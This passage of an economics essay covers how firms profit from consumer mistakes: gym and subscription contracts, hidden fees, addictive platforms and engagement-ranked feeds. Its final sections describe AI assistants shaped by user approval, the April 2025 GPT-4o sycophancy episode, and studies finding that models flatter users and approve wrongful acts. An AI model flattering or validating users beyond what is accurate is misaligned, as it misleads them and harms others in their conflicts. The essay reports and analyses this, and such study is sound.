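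The $20 billion leaves out any harm that builds up over years of use, which the experiment was too short to measure. The larger figures have a different problem. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that earlier studies of what platforms are worth either hold everyone else's use fixed or assume that it doesn't affect non-users. A student who demands $55 to leave TikTok while others stay would count as gaining $55 from it, even if he would pay for it to disappear. It is uncertain how much of the estimated value would remain after correcting for this, because the evidence for the trap comes from college students thinking about an event that never took place. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest studying small groups who deactivate their accounts together, which participants would find more believable than an entire university leaving at once.

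## How competing firms respond to buyers' mistakes

If a company profits from its customers' mistakes, a rival should be able to win those customers by pointing out the mistakes and offering a better deal. The economist Carl Shapiro made this argument in 1995 about machines that need expensive supplies or repairs. A manufacturer could raise the price of the machine, lower the price of the supplies and tell buyers that they would pay less overall. Competition would then protect even people who know little and plan badly. But this works only if the rival profits from teaching buyers and they take the better deal once they see it.

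### Contracts for people who overestimate themselves

Suppose a woman expects to go to the gym ten times a month but will actually go four times. Her gym lowers its charge per visit by $1 and raises its monthly fee by $9. She thinks she will save $1 a month, but she ends up paying $5 more. The gym gains from every such change, so it has a reason to keep lowering the charge until visits are free, even if each visit costs it something in towels and wear.

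DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004), in *Contract Design and Self-Control*, show how firms design contracts around present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs and benefits. A gym visit takes effort today and improves health later, so someone unaware of this bias overestimates how often she will go. A credit card lets a person buy now and pay later, so someone unaware of the bias underestimates how much he will borrow. Suppose he expects to owe $200 for a year but will owe $1,000. If a bank raises its interest rate by five percentage points and gives him $15 for opening an account, he expects to gain $5 but loses $35.

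Competition doesn't remove these contracts. A gym that kept its visit charge and a lower monthly fee would look more expensive to the woman, so it would lose her. Rivals compete away the extra profit by lowering monthly fees or offering bigger gifts, so customers get some of their money back. But the contract still depends on their mistake, and the borrower still faces an interest rate he would have avoided if he had known himself better. Someone who foresees her own present bias may be happy with free visits, because they make it easier to go.

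*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) examines the records of 7,752 people who joined three health clubs in New England from 1997 onwards. At the two larger clubs, members could pay $70 to $85 a month, ten times the monthly fee for a year, or $100 for a ten-visit pass. In their first six months, the 866 members who had monthly contracts and no significant subsidy from an employer paid an average of about $75 a month and came 4.4 times a month, or $17.27 a visit. Four in five of them would have saved money by using ten-visit passes. Those who joined early in the study spent an average of $1,423 over their membership and could have saved $614 of it.

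Monthly members were also slow to cancel. On average, 2.3 full months passed between their last visit and the end of their contract, which cost them $187. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that someone who plans well would put off a simple cancellation letter for ten days at most. Monthly members paid extra for the freedom to quit at any time, yet they were 17% more likely than annual members to be enrolled after 14 months. The annual contract ended automatically, and people who chose it lost almost nothing on average compared with paying per visit.

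The evidence on what members expected is thinner, coming from 48 gym users in a Californian shopping mall. They predicted 9.5 visits for the next month, while members of the New England clubs averaged 4.2. When interviewers asked them to imagine going five times a month, 30 of the 48 preferred the ten-visit pass. Most people therefore seem to choose the monthly fee because they expect to go more often. The other 18 would still have chosen the monthly fee, perhaps to make themselves go or because they dislike paying each time. Pressure from sales staff could also explain many of the results.

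A lack of competition is unlikely to explain why some health club members overpaid. Ownership of American health clubs is among the least concentrated of any industry. The members who overpaid could have spent less by paying per visit at their own club, and 82 of the 97 clubs in the Boston area let people pay that way.

### The hotel with a hidden charge

A rival might do better by explaining the mistake to buyers, as Shapiro suggested. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, Gabaix and Laibson (2006) show how this strategy can fail even when advertising is free and everybody understands the advertisements.

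Suppose a hotel room costs $100 to supply. The hotel also charges $20 for an add-on, such as parking, that costs it nothing to provide. Three-quarters of guests don't think about parking when they book, and pay the $20 when they arrive. The rest expect the charge and avoid it, for example by taking a taxi, at a cost of $5 in money and trouble. The hotel earns an average of 0.75 × $20 = $15 per guest from parking, so competition drives the room price down to $85. The naive guests pay $105 in total, while the alert ones bear a cost of $90.

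An honest hotel now opens across the street. It charges $100 with free parking, just enough to cover its costs, and advertises its rivals' trick. Guests who miss the advertisement compare $85 with $100 and stay away. Guests who read it learn that they can take the $85 room, avoid the parking and be $10 better off than at the honest hotel. The advertisement helps the guests and hurts the old hotels, but the honest hotel gets no customers from it. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

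The old hotels would rather not serve the alert guests, on whom they lose $15 each, but can't tell which guests are alert when they book. So the naive guests pay for the alert guests' discount. The arrangement also wastes effort, because a quarter of guests go to some trouble to avoid parking that costs the hotel nothing.

The trick stops working if there are too few naive guests. If they made up only a fifth, parking would bring in $4 per guest and the room would cost $96. An alert guest would then bear $101, and the honest hotel could win her at $100. In general, if α is the share of naive buyers, e the cost of avoiding the add-on and p its price, hiding the price can survive competition when

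α > e/p

Here e/p is 5/20, so the trick survives if more than a quarter of guests are naive. Surprisingly, it survives more easily when the add-on is easy to avoid. If avoiding the parking cost $18, informed guests would face a total cost of $103 at the old hotels and would move to the honest one.

Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that many buyers do overlook such costs. Only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine, and half the respondents in a British survey knew nothing about their own bank's charges for common services. People learn to avoid charges after paying them, and bank customers pay less in add-on fees the longer they stay. But new customers keep arriving, old ones forget, and firms invent new charges, so experience probably ends particular tricks but not the practice as a whole.

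### When more competition makes platforms more addictive

Firms that offer free products can still compete for users' time. In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) model free platforms that earn money from attention and choose how addictive to be. A more addictive platform is worse to belong to, but once a person has joined, each extra minute on it is more tempting. Endless scrolling and intrusive notifications might have this effect. The user sees how addictive each platform is, decides which to join and then divides her time among those she has joined.

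Competition between platforms has two opposing effects. A user with several platforms loses less by quitting one, so each has to be good enough for her to join. But each can also make itself more addictive to win her time from the others. Which effect is stronger depends on how much time she can spare.

In one of their examples, a user who spends an amount of attention a on a platform with addictiveness d gets a benefit of 1 − e^(−(a−d)), and each unit of attention costs her 0.5 because she could have done something else with it. Working the example through for a user with little time and one with more gives these results:

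| Most attention she can give | Number of platforms | Addictiveness | Her net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

If a user has little free time, she would give all of it to a single platform anyway, so the platform gains nothing by being addictive. When a rival arrives, both platforms become more addictive to get a larger share of her time, and she is worse off despite having more choice. If she has more time, a single platform makes itself more addictive until she is about to leave. A rival then helps her, because she could quit one platform and use the other instead.

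The result for scarce time depends partly on the assumption that a single platform won't make itself worse for no gain. Ichihashi and Kim can drop this assumption if addictive features cost money to develop. If the features cost enough, competing platforms are more addictive than platforms acting together, however much time the user has. The platforms would then earn more if they could agree to limit how addictive they are.

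Other changes to the model favour competition. If a user could join only one platform, two or more rivals would compete to be the one chosen, and none would be addictive. Competition also improves quality when a feature makes a platform both better to join and more attractive to spend time on, as a good search function might. Platforms that charge a fixed price and earn nothing from attention have no reason to be addictive. But users aren't always better off paying, since the price may leave them worse off than the addictive features would have.

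Ichihashi and Kim's theory assumes a single user who knows what she is joining, and they do not test it on data. People who don't foresee the effect of addictive features would do less to punish platforms for them, which would weaken the benefits of competition. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) gives another theoretical example, in which a hypothetical Instagram's most profitable policy becomes more addictive when its rivals start to serve more addictive content.

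### Phishing for phools

In their 2015 book *Phishing for Phools*, the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller generalize from cases like these. They argue that if people have a weakness that someone can profit from, some firm will take the opportunity, just as supermarket shoppers quickly join any short checkout queue, which keeps the queues about equally long. "Phishing" here means getting people to do things that serve the phisher's interests and not their own, and a "phool" is anyone who falls for it. One of their examples is Cinnabon, which sells 880-calorie cinnamon rolls in airports and shopping malls, where people passing by will smell them. If its managers decided to stop, another company could take over the sites.

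This explains well why one firm's good intentions may change little. But the argument applies equally to honest sellers. If a firm can make money by protecting people from their weaknesses, someone should take that opportunity too. Akerlof and Shiller themselves give a chapter to people and organisations that resist phishing, including business owners who want to keep a good name. So the general argument doesn't establish which kind of opportunity is more profitable in a particular market.

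### Repeat customers, reviews and warranties

A restaurant could save $10 tonight by serving a diner old fish. If it makes $4 on each of her meals and she would have come back 20 more times, it risks losing $80 of profit. It has no such reason to be careful with a tourist who is leaving tomorrow. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler set out this logic in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). It implies that competition also removes the firm's reason to protect its reputation when it drives the profit on each meal close to zero.

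Restaurant hygiene fits the theory fairly well. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* (2009), found better hygiene in chain restaurants and in places with more repeat customers. But hygiene improved significantly when Los Angeles County made restaurants display their inspection grades, so reputation alone had not kept many kitchens clean. Diners can't see the kitchen and may not know which meal made them ill.

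Online reviews let a tourist benefit from other people's experience. In *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011), Michael Luca used the fact that the review site Yelp rounds average ratings to the nearest half star. Two restaurants with averages of 3.24 and 3.26 are almost equally good, but Yelp displays three stars for the first and three and a half for the second. By comparing such restaurants in Seattle, Luca estimated that an extra star raises revenue by 5% to 9%. Only independent restaurants gained, not chains, whose quality people already knew.

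Firms can also buy good reviews. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio followed products on Amazon whose sellers recruited fake reviewers through Facebook groups. Ratings and sales rose for a while, but after the recruiting stopped, ratings fell and one-star reviews became more common. Real buyers' reviews therefore corrected the inflated ratings, but only after others had bought a poor product.

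Even honest reviews report only what customers have noticed. A gambler who thinks he breaks even may give his betting app five stars, and a cigarette brand could get excellent reviews from people who will develop lung disease in 30 years. Independent experts can tell buyers some of what reviews miss. Gabaix and Laibson mention magazines such as *Consumer Reports*, but add that non-profit advisers may lack money and commercial ones may have reasons to give bad advice. Personal finance magazines, for example, tend to recommend actively managing investments, which gives readers a reason to keep buying the magazine.

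A warranty can signal quality even to buyers who know nothing about the product. Suppose repairing a fridge costs $300, and 2% of a good maker's fridges fail compared with 20% of a bad maker's. A promise of free repairs costs the good maker an average of $6 a fridge and the bad one $60, so the bad maker can't copy it cheaply. Hyundai, whose cars had a poor reputation in America, introduced a ten-year warranty on engines and transmissions there in 1998. Its annual American sales rose from about 90,000 that year to 400,000 in 2003. Improved quality and low prices must explain much of this rise, but the warranty gave buyers a reason to believe the cars had improved.

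A warranty works only if the buyer and seller can both verify the failure. They can check whether a gearbox is broken, but not whether someone wasted an evening, so a seller who offered refunds for regret would attract false claims from people who had enjoyed the product. Warranties therefore work best for durable goods with hidden defects and do little for products that people overuse.

### Customers who see the trap coming

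Buyers sometimes turn down offers that could exploit their mistakes. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2023), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, ran an experiment with two million readers of a European newspaper. Some were offered a trial that became a paid subscription unless they cancelled, and others a trial that ended automatically. Automatic renewal reduced subscriptions by 24%, and the newspaper had 10% fewer subscribers over two years. Many readers evidently declined the offer because they expected to forget to cancel.

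Other readers took the renewing contract, and about half of them ended up paying for a subscription they didn't want, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. More than 40% of potential subscribers did not foresee that they would behave this way. Such readers give firms a reason to use automatic renewal. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) studied what happens when a bank replaces a customer's payment card, so that a subscription lapses unless she enters the new number. Cancellations jumped in those months at all ten services they studied. They estimate that customers' failure to cancel roughly doubles sellers' revenue on average, for a given number of initial subscribers. An earlier version of the study, summarised in NBER's *Consumer Inattention and Subscription Renewals*, put the gain at 14% to more than 200%.

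The number of initial subscribers did change at the newspaper. If a firm loses 24% of its sign-ups but earns twice as much from each of the rest, its revenue still rises by about 50% (0.76 × 2 = 1.52). If it earns only 14% more from each, its revenue falls by 13%. The calculation is rough because it combines different products and leaves out any later damage to the firm's reputation. But it suggests that customers' foresight can deter some firms without deterring the average one.

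Strulov-Shlain is more optimistic. He told Chicago Booth that exploiting inertia "isn't healthy for long-term business", and named Netflix and Amazon as companies that had understood this. Amazon is now a poor example, because in 2025 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a case in which the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of enrolling people in Prime without their consent and making it hard to leave.

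### Selling self-control

People who foresee their mistakes may also pay a firm to prevent them. Employers are well placed to sell this help because they gain when workers stick to their plans. *Self-Control at Work* describes a year-long experiment in which data-entry workers could choose a contract that cut their pay if they produced too little and paid nothing extra if they produced a lot. A worker who trusted herself would have no reason to choose it, but some workers did, and they produced more.

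An independent seller has a harder time. The phone users in the 2020 experiment gave up only a few dollars to keep their time limits, and naive people would pay nothing. The seller also has to teach people that they have a problem before they will buy, but once they know, they can use the free limits already on their phones. This puts the seller in the same position as the honest hotel.

People who do buy help with self-control may choose badly. John's *When Commitment Fails* argues that someone who only partly understands her own weakness can choose a contract with a penalty too small to make her follow through, and then both fail and pay the penalty. The paper presents evidence that this happens often. Most of the Filipino smokers who signed a savings contract lost their deposits this way. A company that kept such deposits would earn more from customers who failed than from those who succeeded.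 Many gyms already do, since some people buy a membership to make themselves exercise, and a member who keeps paying but never comes costs the gym less than one who does.

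## When a feed learns from what users do

A social media company can change its product for each user many times a day, using records of what she did a moment ago, whereas a gym offers everyone the same few contracts.

### From clicks to the next post

Suppose a woman opens a video app and sees a cooking lesson, a football clip and a quarrel between two celebrities. She skips the lesson, watches half the clip and watches the quarrel twice. The app records this and scores thousands of other videos by predicting how she would react to them, based on what she and similar users did before. It shows her the videos with the highest scores, records her reactions and repeats the process. After a few rounds, she may see little except quarrels.

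The score usually combines several predictions. If a like counts for 1 point and a share for 5, a video with a 30% chance of a like and a 10% chance of a share scores 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, report that in April 2023 Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

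This process applies revealed preference automatically, one click at a time. A click is weaker evidence than a purchase, because a shopper who buys bread gives up money she could have spent on apples, while a viewer gives up a few seconds and may not think about the alternatives. Mistakes also have quicker consequences. If economists misread a purchase, the shop's shelves stay the same. If the software treats an idle click as a preference, it changes what the user sees next, and her later clicks come from that narrower selection. (Developers use people's ratings to train chatbots in a similar way.)

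### The host who refills the bowl

Advertising gives companies a reason to hold users' attention, but Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) that feeds could go wrong even without advertising. They compare a platform to a well-meaning host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest has eaten nearly all of them. She may have loved the chips, or she may have been hoping he would take the bowl away. If she had finished a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be fine.

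In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. After each item, the impulsive self carries on to the next one without thinking with probability p, which they call the "moreishness" of the content. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. While the user is still interested, each item is worth v to her on average. For every item she views, she gives up W, the value of what she could have done instead. After each item, she is still interested with probability q.

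A visit therefore has two phases. She first views 1/(1 − q) items on average that she wants to see, gaining v − W from each. She then views another p/(1 − p) on average after she has had enough, losing W on each. Adding the phases gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If her expected utility is negative, she doesn't open the app, and both figures are zero. Here is what happens when v is 1.5 and W is 1:

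| Feed | p | Items she wants | Items she views | Her utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More moreish | 1/2 | 5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| More moreish still | 2/3 | 5 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Too moreish | 3/4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 7 | 7 | 3.5 |

A company that counts only the items she views can't tell the third feed from the last. She views seven items on both, but gets seven times as much out of the last.

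The table also shows why a heavy user might suddenly quit. As the feed becomes more moreish, her sessions lengthen until they reach 7.5 items, where her utility is zero. If the feed becomes any more moreish, she stops opening the app. Her ability to quit therefore protects her only from a feed that would leave her worse off than not using it. Becker and Murphy's rational addict also quits abruptly, but because past consumption increases the desire to consume more. This user has no habit, and quits because she expects to get stuck if she opens the app.

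Moreish content isn't always bad for her, because a video that is hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + p. Her utility then peaks when p is about 0.55 and she views 6.2 items a session. A company that maximises session length would keep raising p until she views 11.9 items, when her utility has fallen back to zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the best content for the user in only two ways. Either it is more moreish, or it holds her interest for longer while giving her less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have done. If neither difference can be large, maximising engagement is nearly as good as maximising welfare. Suppose p is never above a, and the average value of all content is within b of some figure v₀. The user then loses at most

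2bT + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

where T is the session length at which she is best off. If a and b are both 0.02, v₀ is 1.5 and T is 5, the loss is at most 0.23, compared with a utility of about 2.5.

If sessions get longer but fewer people visit, a company's content is probably too moreish. The company can also test for this by suggesting a break. Many people will leave if they had already had enough, but few will if they were still interested.

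The model is theoretical, and it probably exaggerates the harm by assuming that every item in the second phase is worth nothing to the user. Allcott and colleagues, who attributed 31% of social media use to self-control problems, instead modelled people as almost willing to spend the extra time. But the theoretical model is optimistic in assuming that the user correctly predicts how a visit will go, because a naive user would keep opening a feed that makes her worse off.

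### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Milli and colleagues tested whether a real feed gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and had them install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers separately collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The chronological tweets provide a baseline because people choose whom to follow, and someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets under any ranking.

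Tweets selected by Twitter's ranking were angrier than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading them, users felt worse about the other political side and slightly better about their own.

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking, so by revealed preference they liked it better. But participants said they wanted the political tweets it selected less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. Across all tweets they preferred Twitter's selection, though only by 0.06 standard deviations. The ranking must therefore have done better than the chronological feed on non-political tweets, so what people did and what they said conflicted only over politics.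 That is a point in favour of engagement as a guide to what users want.

The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets she most wanted to see out of roughly 20. These tweets expressed more happiness and less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's selection, and were less partisan and less hostile. But the feed was less partisan mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It had less hostility towards her own side but about as much towards the other.

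So asking people what they want could make their feeds more pleasant and more one-sided. Someone might say she doesn't want her political opponents' tweets and still, on reflection, be glad to have read a fair-minded one. There were also only 20 tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so few may have been civil tweets from the other side. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostility without showing readers more of their own side.

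The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall, and they judged tweets in a survey, not while scrolling. The study also covers only one moment. Twitter's ranking may have influenced whom people follow and what they post over the years, in which case the chronological feed already reflected some of its effects.

### Training a feed by skipping

A user who dislikes her feed can try to change it by skipping videos that tempt her. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how far ahead she has to look for this to be worthwhile. In its model, her reflective self decides whether to start a video, and her impulsive self decides how long she watches. The software shows her whatever it expects her to watch longest, and updates its estimate of her tastes after each choice.

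Suppose celebrity gossip holds everyone longer than science lessons do. She gets 10 units of value from a lesson and 8 from gossip, but most other users prefer gossip, so the software shows her gossip first. In the simplest case, a single skip reveals that she is different, since people who prefer gossip never skip it. Skipping costs her 8 units now and gains her 2 on every later video. If she values each video at γ times the one before it, skipping pays when γ is above 8/10. Shirali expresses this as a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) videos, which must be longer than

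10/(10 − 8) = 5 videos

If her horizon is shorter, she watches the gossip every time and the software has no reason to offer anything else.

The closer the two kinds of video are in value, the further ahead she needs to look. If gossip were worth 9.5 units to her, she would need to look 20 videos ahead. But she would then lose only half a unit per video by giving in, so needing to look far ahead doesn't imply a large harm.

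A button that signals disinterest makes this easier, even if it takes some effort to press. Suppose pressing it costs her 1 unit, and gossip holds her twice as long as a lesson. She can press the button and still watch gossip slightly less than half the time. If she watched it more often, gossip would again be the better choice for the software, because it holds her twice as long. Her first step now brings about 4 − 1 = 3 units instead of nothing, and the horizon she needs falls to

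(10 − 3)/(10 − 8) = 3.5 videos

Other users affect how much she has to give up. If enough of them share her taste, the software shows lessons from the start. Like a radio listener, she is better served when her tastes are more common.

Shirali assumes that users know what each video is worth to them and that the software interprets their behaviour perfectly. Real feeds are harder to steer. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which users struggled to make recommendations match their stated preferences, even with buttons for doing so.

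### Whether a better ranking keeps users

A company that earns money from attention is unlikely to adopt a ranking that drives people away, so going back to chronological order looks risky. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a seven-week experiment by Gauthier and colleagues on X (formerly Twitter). Switching people from the chronological feed to the company's ranking increased their engagement. Switching people the other way had no comparable effect, perhaps because they still followed accounts they had found through the ranking.

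A company may lose little by making smaller changes. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 1,256 people on X. According to Milli and colleagues, moving hostile political posts down the feed did not reduce how much people liked and shared posts. Participants in the Twitter audit had often said they didn't want to see posts like these.

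*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test that ran from September 2024 to February 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives. Some alternatives promoted posts that were compassionate or likely to appeal to both parties, and one added news from reliable sources. On average, the new rankings reduced daily time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes. They also narrowed the gap between how people felt about their own party and the other party by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

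The result for X suggests that a company's existing ranking doesn't always maximize the time users spend, so the company may be able to improve a feed without reducing that time. But these rankings followed the researchers' view of what would be good for society, and users reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly with the added news and with posts that challenged political stereotypes. That effect is uncertain, since the project's own post, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, notes that questions placed inside the feeds showed no effects. The extension also couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

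In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults designed news feeds for imaginary users. Their comments suggested that platforms keep using engagement because it suits their business, not because it reflects what users value. But a company can also profit from asking users directly. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Meta used short surveys to ask people how well a video matched their interests, trained a model to predict their answers, and gave a modest boost to videos with high predicted scores. In a test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and engagement rose by 5.2%. Users also came back more reliably.

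Meta's result is good evidence that stated preferences can improve a feed without hurting the business. It is weaker evidence about considered preferences, because people answer the survey right after a video, when they may still be in the mood to scroll. The survey score is also only one input to the ranking, alongside predicted engagement.

Which question a company asks also matters. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a study by Meta researchers, compared three survey questions across 18 countries: whether a video matched the user's interests, whether it was worth her time, and how likely she was to return for more posts like it. Adding answers to the third question raised the accuracy of predictions about who would come back the next day from 78% to 83%. The other two made no significant difference.

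The researchers then adjusted the ranking using predicted answers to the third question, about returning. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large, and users reported less content and marked fewer videos as "not interested". These changes suggest people liked the feed somewhat better. Ranking by whether videos were worth people's time might have raised retention too, as Meta's interest survey did, but the researchers tested only the question about returning. That question is a poor guide to welfare where self-control is weak, because a smoker who wants to quit could truthfully answer that she is very likely to buy another pack tomorrow.

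## When AI assistants are shaped by users' approval

A feed can only select from existing posts, but a chatbot writes a new reply every time. Its developers shape those replies partly by finding out which ones people prefer. If people prefer to hear that they are right, this can lead to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what is accurate or warranted.

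### How approval enters a model

Developers first train a model to predict text from a huge collection of writing, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Next, they use *preference training*. In a common version, raters compare candidate replies and say which they prefer, and training then makes replies like the preferred ones more likely (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, *Position*).

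Users' approval can also shape an assistant through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a reply. Before a release, a company can give the new version to a small share of users in an *A/B test*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company looks at these users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between replies shown side by side, and how they use the product. The test doesn't change the model, but the company can use the results to decide whether to release it to everyone.

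During training, developers score replies on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The weight of each signal can change which reply training favors. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on a company's main signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 6 and 8. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, 7.4 to 6.4. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, 7 to 6.5, and the model learns to flatter even though nobody at the company wanted it to.

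A user who skips a video mostly changes her own feed, but if she gives an AI assistant's reply a thumbs-up, she may help change the replies that millions of other people get, because they share the same model. Someone who wants blunt criticism may therefore get an assistant shaped by people who don't want it.

Anderson and colleagues think approval is a good guide when people can judge an answer immediately, for example by running code. It is a worse guide when someone asks whether to leave her husband. She may not know for years whether the advice was good, and by then nobody will connect the outcome to the reply she rated.

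### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were talking to. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The new model did well in automated tests, and the users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy, so it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval. It chose the users' approval and released the update on 24 and 25 April.

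The model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

OpenAI had roughly followed the principle of consumer sovereignty. It let users try a product and released it because they liked it, but within days it called that decision wrong. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to block releases over bad model behaviour even if A/B tests looked good, which would put its staff's judgement above users' first impressions.

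Users' complaints probably did more than cancellations to correct the mistake. Few monthly subscribers could have cancelled in four days, and OpenAI describes watching early usage and feedback, not losing customers. Still, the company fixed the problem in less than a week without a court or regulator ordering it to, presumably because its reputation was at stake. This counts in favour of markets. But the flattery was unusually easy to notice. A milder version would have given users less reason to complain and would probably have passed the same A/B test.

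### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Many users complained that the new model was cold, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in early 2026, despite pleas from a small group of devoted users.

Users' complaints worked the first time, though only paying users got their model back. The second time, the remaining users pleaded just as hard but failed, because there were too few of them for their departure to matter much to a company of OpenAI's size. Complaints seem to have more influence when a company also stands to lose money.

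The protests don't show whether GPT-4o was good for the people who missed it, since a smoker would also protest if her brand disappeared. Some users may have lost something they would value on reflection, such as a patient listener, and others a source of praise that was bad for them, but both groups would write the same angry posts.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT to learn how users see flattery. Some users had tested the model by proposing bad business ideas or pretending to be someone else. Others had compared its answers with those of rival chatbots. Users had also found ways to get blunter replies, such as giving the model a persona. So at least some customers notice flattery, dislike it and know where to find an alternative.

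But users who were isolated or dealing with trauma often wanted affirmation and said it helped them. A company that listens to complaints will therefore hear opposite demands. The study can't show how common each group is, because the researchers searched for posts about flattery, and Reddit posters aren't typical users.

A company could let each user choose a personality, as OpenAI planned to do. Anderson and colleagues want AI companies to offer at least one optional mode that aims at long-term wellbeing. A user might ask the assistant in this mode to coach and challenge her. But as with other commitment devices, someone who doesn't see her own weakness would have no reason to turn the mode on.

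### What flattery does to a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) measured how often 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta approved of what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models approved 49% more often than people did. When users described harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models approved in 47% of cases.

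The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. Because of this selection, the models could only match the forum's verdict or be more lenient, and any second group of judges would probably have sided with a few of the posters too. But 51% is a lot of disagreement, and the result held up when the researchers used other people's judgements as the baseline.

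Three experiments with a total of 2,405 Americans tested the effects of such approval. In two, people imagined being in the wrong in a conflict taken from the forum, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

| | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
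| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. It made no significant difference whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI.

Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more likely to say they would come back for similar advice. They often described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair", and users who think the advice was fair are unlikely to complain. The person they quarrelled with may never get an apology, and the ratings don't include that person's view.

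These experiments included no neutral replies, because participants tended to read them as approval. The results therefore show the difference between the effects of approving and disapproving replies, and part of that difference may come from the disapproval. In the real conflicts, some participants may have been in the right, in which case the disapproving replies misled them. The harm from approval is clearer in the imagined conflicts, where other people had judged the behaviour to be wrong.

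Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem of AI flattery. Their results support this only in part, because people rated the model right after one conversation and never had to decide whether to keep using it. Someone who follows flattering advice and loses a friend may blame the chatbot and switch to a different one. But she may instead blame the friend, because the harm from bad advice is harder to trace to its source than a credit card fee listed on a bill.

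### Whether users' tastes are to blame

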